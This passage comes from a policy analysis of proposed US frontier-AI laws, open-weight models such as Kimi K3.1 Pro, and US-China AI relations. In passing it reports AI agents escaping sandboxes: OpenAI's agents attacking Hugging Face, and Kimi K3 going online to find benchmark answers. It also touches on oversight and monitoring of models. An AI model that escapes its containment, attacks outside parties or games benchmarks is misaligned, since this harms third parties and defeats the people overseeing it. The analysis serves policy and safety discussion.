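There are also few people who can do such checking, and they move between the institutions involved. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. California benefits from hiring somebody who understands the law so well. But a regulator that competes with developers for the same small group of experts will often fail to hire them.

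### Six months of drafts in Washington

At the start of the summer, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it too weak to justify overriding state laws.

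Obernolte and Trahan turned the June draft's sections on frontier models into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, describes the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress. The bill also improved the draft's definition of an incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June definition did not require actual harm, unlike the state laws, but it omitted models that deceive their developers. The July definition includes both loss of control and deception, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Under that definition, OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing that the attack on Hugging Face was not an incident.

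Progress then slowed, and by 17 September none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor for a vote (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Two days after that report, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to Senate leaders to ask for government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further.

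The December proposals are much closer to that letter than to the June draft. None of the three would override stronger state laws, a shift that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls remarkable.

### MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who tests the models and whether the government sets the standard a model must meet.

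| | Who tests | Who can block a model | When duties begin | Does stricter state law survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, by withholding approval | Approval comes before each release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Yes |
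| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | The July version gave the regulator 180 days to write the main rules | Yes |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require a licence for every advanced model before release. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress should require independent monitors at all AI companies, not just the willing ones.

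If a test suggests inconclusively that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, licensing keeps the model off the market until somebody resolves the doubt, whereas a power to block lets it go on sale unless an official is prepared to say that it is dangerous. Developers would face a heavier burden under MONITOR and would gain less from tests that nobody can interpret.

A licensing law would change US practice less than it might seem. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's secret testing framework already amounts to licensing, and Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect turn current practice into law. A developer refused a licence under a public statute could at least find out which rule it had failed to meet and challenge the decision in court.

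The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also lists civil penalties and describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

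SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. The July attack fits this description well, because nobody at OpenAI ordered it and Hugging Face was not a customer who had accepted OpenAI's terms of use.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. The government could still stop a dangerous model, but it would have no published standard to judge the model against. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), named Obernolte as the member introducing it. He has not formally signed on to the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

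### A legal limit on the speed of progress

Of the three, only SAFE would let the government control how fast a company's models improve. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require a developer to set and stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs it uses to build its models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which they think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

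OpenAI's pretraining loss shows how a bound on growth could work. At its recent rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. If CAISI capped the fall at 0.05 a year, the same drop would take more than 14 months, and evaluators would have most of that time to study the models in between. However, a company held back on one measure may push harder on something the measure misses, such as reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer warned about OpenAI's proposal.

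A bound on inputs is easier to check, because evaluators can count chips or hours of computing time, but it becomes looser as researchers learn to do more with the same resources. CAISI could use both kinds, but whoever drafts the rules will have to decide who proposes the figures. Under the wording that Hashim and colleagues quote, companies specify their own bounds. If CAISI could not reject a generous bound, the bounds would be much like the thresholds companies have been choosing for themselves since the Seoul summit.

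"Meaningful" oversight of AI research also needs to be defined with a number. Suppose AI agents at one company run 5,000 experiments a week and a person needs ten minutes to check each. Checking them all would take about 830 hours, but ten people working 40-hour weeks have only 400. They could check fewer than half of the experiments, or approve all of them after a glance. CAISI might instead require a person to approve only the most important decisions, such as starting a large training run or giving agents new access. Given the July events, restarts after a failure may belong on that list too.

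These powers overlap with Amodei's proposal for a waiting period before developers use a new model to help build the next one. His proposal would be simpler to apply, because a regulator would only have to check that enough time had passed. But the powers in SAFE would let CAISI choose a different tool if waiting periods had little effect.

### Enough people to test the models

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The think tank concludes that the testing requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

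If five developers each release six models a year and one team of evaluators needs three weeks for each model, the team can finish 17 of the 30. With a deadline, the other 13 reach the public without a completed evaluation, while with licensing they wait in a queue that grows every year, and companies start to press the agency to approve models faster. A second team would solve the problem here at modest cost, but SAFE would need more than that because its evaluators would also test models meant only for internal use.

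There is also disagreement about whether those teams should work for the government. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a new Commerce Department official would have licensed these organisations, which would answer the objection that SAFA's members would be certifying their own auditors. Private evaluators can pay staff more than the government can, and they already have experience. But developers might still choose which licensed organisation to hire, and an organisation that depends on repeat business has reason to be lenient.

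The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a private evaluation industry built from scratch. This is a good argument while the field is so small, but it depends on CAISI being able to hire, and CAISI has had trouble keeping even a director. Government evaluators also answer to a Commerce Secretary whom the president can dismiss, so a company on bad terms with the White House might reasonably fear them more than it feared METR.

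### Why companies might want to be bound

Laws apply even to companies that would never join a voluntary agreement. Meta declined to sign the European code, Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the White House accord, and SAFA would begin with only three members. A federal statute would cover all of these companies. It would also spare developers the choice between acting alone and risking an antitrust suit. Without a company's agreement, only a government can impose on it the kind of fine that changes the first payoff table.

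A company's general support for legislation does not show what it wants the law to say. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Six weeks later, Amodei was calling for mandatory government testing. He may have changed his mind or responded to the criticism. Either way, legislators have good reason to read a company's draft bills as well as its chief executive's essays.

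### Cost, and rules that age badly

These laws mostly exempt small companies, so the fixed costs that worry SAFA's critics are less of a problem. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The July FRONTIER Act covered companies that spend heavily on AI research, so that smaller ones could avoid what a supporter quoted in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* called "unnecessary federal red tape".

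A better objection is that developers would have to comply with several governments' rules. A developer with a serious cybersecurity breach may have five days to report it under the European code and 15 in California. From January 2027, it will have 72 hours in New York. A federal rule would add another form and perhaps another definition. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported the July bill, wanted uniform standards instead of fifty different sets. But a large developer can meet the shortest deadline and send each government much the same report, and SB 53 already allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. The main expense would come if states required incompatible safeguards, but so far they have mostly copied one another.

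Rigidity is harder to avoid, because both the European and the Californian thresholds are based on the number of operations used in training. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations in 2026 will need only a quarter of that in 2028. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without coming under SB 53. A threshold based on ability would last longer, but ability is difficult to measure. California requires a state department to recommend changes to its definitions every year, but this helps only if the legislature acts on the recommendations.

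SAFE deals with this by letting CAISI write and revise the standards, which is sensible because a good monitoring method can become unreliable within a year. It also gives officials wide discretion over which company may release a model and when. The sponsors promise due process, which in practice would have to include published reasons and a quick appeal, because a company that wins its case after nine months has already lost its lead over competitors.

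In the two years before its plan of November 2026, Australia moved away from binding rules. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including a requirement that people be able to control a system or intervene. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped these and relied instead on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute, which would study the risks and advise regulators. This kept costs low and gave the government time to learn. But an institute that cannot demand access sees only what developers choose to show it, and Australia has less bargaining power than the United States or the European Union because the leading developers are all abroad.

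### Eighteen months

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three proposals, but they think its biggest problem is the 18-month wait before evaluators begin work. If the length of task that models can finish keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time. Evaluators would then be testing models very different from the ones legislators had in mind.

Some delay is unavoidable, because CAISI would have to hire evaluators and write standards that can withstand a court challenge. The EU took a year after its Act came into effect to produce a code, missed its deadline by two months, and then allowed another year before fines could begin. It has postponed Article 14 because it lacked technical standards. A regulator that hurried might enforce tests that do not measure anything important.

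But some duties do not need a technical standard. Developers could begin reporting incidents within weeks, as the White House's task force has already told them to, and could admit evaluators as soon as CAISI had any to send. Starting early would make SAFE's emergency powers much more useful. The Commerce Secretary could order a halt almost immediately after the law passed, but for the next year and a half there would be no evaluators inside the companies and developers would have no binding duty to report what had gone wrong. In late May 2026, only OpenAI's own employees could have recognised the danger there, so a Secretary with full power to stop the company's tests would not have known there was any reason to do so.

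The 18 months also start only when the president signs the bill. This Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill it has not passed by then has to start again. Democrats will control the next Congress, which improves the prospects of all three proposals. But President Trump still opposes federal legislation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. SAFE has one Republican sponsor. If it became law in the middle of 2027, most of its duties would begin around the end of 2028.

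## Kimi K3.1 Pro and developers outside the agreements

American law would have little power over some of the developers closest behind the leaders. On 23 October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and on 4 November it published the model's weights for anyone to download. Moonshot has not signed the White House accord and has no part in the plans for SAFA. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for a year, a customer who wanted a better coding agent could wait for Moonshot's.

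### What a developer gives up with the weights

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models like Kimi from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Either way, the developer gives up the control that Anthropic keeps by running Claude on its own computers.

A company that downloads Kimi can run it on its own servers with no internet connection. The files for the previous model, Kimi K3, totaled 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. That is roughly the memory of eight high-end AI chips, so running a copy takes an expensive server, though a criminal group could rent one. Moonshot cannot see what the copy does or make anyone replace it. Even an order from the European Commission to take the model off the market would not delete the copies already on customers' machines.

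When OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox in July, OpenAI eventually traced the attack to them and could stop them. If agents running on a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro did the same, Moonshot would probably never know, and only whoever was running the copy could switch it off. The White House accord calls for monitoring during deployment, which is impossible for downloaded copies unless every user agrees to it.

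A developer can still train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train the refusals out. A more durable precaution is to avoid teaching the model dangerous skills, and Moonshot tried this with hacking.

### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

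Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the removed material. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. An agent gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run commands the agent chooses. The version trained on everything solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version, trained without the removed material, solved 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

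The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Even that may overstate the protection, because attackers can often choose among several targets. If a criminal could get into a hospital's systems through any one of three programs, and the test scores were the chance of breaking each, the criminal would get in 99.9 per cent of the time with the full version, 99.3 per cent with the released version and about 70 per cent with K3. A well-funded group could also train the missing skills back in.

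So Moonshot was cautious without any agreement requiring it, and it published a comparison that Maier suggests other developers could also produce. But it sacrificed little, since the released model still nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 at coding. Companies inside the agreements have behaved in much the same way, adopting precautions more readily when they require little sacrifice. Moonshot's restraint also did not prevent public access to the stronger skill. By Moonshot's own count, V4.1-Flash, an open model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test.

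Moonshot says it made the cut because it does not want open weights to advance the limit of what any AI can do in hacking. It states that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If Moonshot keeps to this rule, a slowdown among the leading American developers would also limit what it releases. But nothing binds Moonshot to the rule, and DeepSeek need not follow it.

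Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, announced in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 as Zhipu.ai. The model could still do harm after the delay. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using fixes that Firefox's developers had written but users had not yet received.

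Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. In the summer, for example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different victims, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack and most hospitals do not.

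### Three months behind, or six

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates an open model's gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a general capability index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out and 93 days on 3 December. It grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the date of measurement alone can change the result by a month.

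The gap is longer for cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models for Epoch AI in October and found that the best open model scored about as well on an index of hacking ability as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. The best open model was GLM-5.3, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public. The two estimates therefore cover different abilities, models and dates. Moonshot's removal of hacking material cannot explain the longer gap, because Epoch AI was measuring another company's model.

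| Measurement | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January | General | Best at each date | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

AISI's July range shows how much the type of task matters. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on short, narrow hacking tasks, but on long attacks against simulated networks it only matched a closed model from the previous November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that Kimi matched a model from June on three new networks with stronger defences, although neither completed the hardest one. The table's figure of about five months is the time from June to the release of Kimi's weights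 in November.

Followers may lag further in hacking than in general ability partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, Forkast reports. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because closed models often refuse to write attacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn much more about ordinary programming than about hacking. But Moonshot's own training has since made K3.1 Pro far better at hacking, so a gap caused by distillation may not last.

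AISI treats the gap as advance notice of when a new ability will be available without the protections that closed developers can apply. If American developers agreed to delay a model with a new hacking skill until software companies had repaired the flaws it could exploit, the companies would have roughly half a year before an open model could exploit the same flaws. That is long enough to be useful for urgent repairs, but much too short for a hospital to replace all its old equipment.

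### If the leaders slowed down

If the leading developers slowed down, followers could catch up. For example, a follower might be three months behind and progressing at the leaders' present speed. If the leaders halved their speed and the follower kept its own, the gap, measured in months of progress at the present speed, would shrink by half a month each month and close in six months. A gap of six to seven months, as in hacking, would take 12 to 14 months to close.

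Open models may already be catching up with closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would draw level in about 11 months even if nobody slowed down. With METR's more recent doubling time of four months for the leading models, catching up would take about ten years. The forecast without a slowdown is therefore very unreliable, because it depends on a small difference between two uncertain rates. But if the leaders halved their speed, open models would draw level in five or six months on either estimate.

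All this assumes that the follower keeps its speed. A follower that learns from the leaders, whether by distillation or by copying published methods and successful products, may slow down too. Suppose a share *s* of the follower's progress depends on the leaders and falls by half when they halve their speed. The follower then moves at 1 − *s*/2 of its original speed, and a three-month gap takes 6/(1 − *s*) months to close.

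| Share that depends on the leaders | Follower's speed | Months until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 |
| Half | 0.75 | 12 |
| Four-fifths | 0.6 | 30 |
| All | 0.5 | Never |

Nobody knows the true share, and it probably changes over time. A follower three months behind can still learn from three months of the leaders' existing work, so it might not slow down at first. Its progress would get harder as it drew level and had less to copy. The follower may therefore catch up sooner than the table suggests but overtake the leaders much later.

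Preventing distillation would also help the leaders. If half of the follower's progress came from distilling the leaders' models, stopping this completely would halve the follower's speed. Leaders who had also halved their own speed would then keep their three-month lead indefinitely. Companies that want to slow down together therefore have good reason to protect their models from copying before they do so.

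### The China objection

The most common objection to American restraint is that it would give China the lead. If the American companies slowed down and Moonshot caught up in six months, the developer of the world's most capable model might be unable to monitor or withdraw it. The Chinese government might also gain a lasting military or economic advantage. Amodei shares this worry, and the third step of his plan combines talks with China and continued controls on exports to it.

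The first reply is that those export controls limit the advanced chips Chinese developers can buy. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. That seven-to-one advantage should make it hard for China to overtake, but Moonshot still came within about three months of the leaders, so catching up evidently takes less computing power than leading. Some developers may also be evading the controls. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. The controls would matter more if progress came to depend on running huge numbers of AI researchers, because each one needs chips.

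A second reply is that the lead is long enough to give up some of it for safety. Anthropic's six-week delay would take less than half of the 93 days that Raschka measured, if Moonshot kept its speed and the other leaders waited too. The real lead may be longer, because Raschka compares only public models and the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This is a fair argument for delays of weeks, but it does not support the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September unless the followers also slow down. The calculation also covers only models with open weights, and a Chinese developer could be keeping a better one private.

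China also has reasons to avoid accidents. Constantin reports that in August Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox to look for a benchmark's answers online, much as OpenAI's agents had done a month earlier. If a Chinese developer lost control of a stronger model, the model would probably harm Chinese networks first. On this view, the two countries face something like the stag hunt.

Chinese documents give this reply some support. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, covers loss of human control and flaws that pass from one model into the products that other companies build on it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments to test their models for serious dangers and be open about the models' limitations. But the government's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 also encourages open-source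 AI, which spreads the technology to countries that cannot build their own. Open release conflicts with human control when a model becomes dangerous, because the developer cannot control copies on other people's servers.

A shared interest is also not enough for cooperation in a stag hunt, because each side has to believe that the other will wait. Google can learn something about Anthropic's conduct from METR, but no evaluator has similar access to developers in both the United States and China. The Chinese government may see an American promise to slow down as an attempt to protect a lead, especially when it comes with export controls. The controls therefore weaken this reply, although they strengthen the first.

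### A hotline and two appeals

The United States and China have agreed on one modest measure, a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, which the White House announced after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control. Beijing did not immediately comment on the announcement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises.

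If agents running on a downloaded copy of Kimi attacked an American power company, U.S. officials might suspect the Chinese state. A call over the channel could keep them from retaliating against the wrong party. But Moonshot cannot see who is using downloaded copies of its model, so Chinese officials might be unable to say who was responsible. The channel also does nothing to slow development or set a standard for either country's companies. Amodei still welcomed it, and it may give officials practice in exchanging information that a later agreement would need.

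Also in September, 21 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement on AI. Such a statement usually changes what companies do only if governments follow it with laws. Sam Altman has argued for common standards at the United Nations Security Council. China and the United States each have a veto there, so the council cannot impose a standard on Moonshot or OpenAI if either government objects.

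Governments could cover open models more usefully by testing them before the weights come out, but the White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models reportedly does not apply to open ones. Governments can sometimes test a model without the developer's permission. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before it published the weights, and anyone could try it during that time. The American and British testing bodies had already published a joint assessment of its predecessor in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The testing bodies could warn hospitals and software companies about what was coming, but only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have stopped the release.
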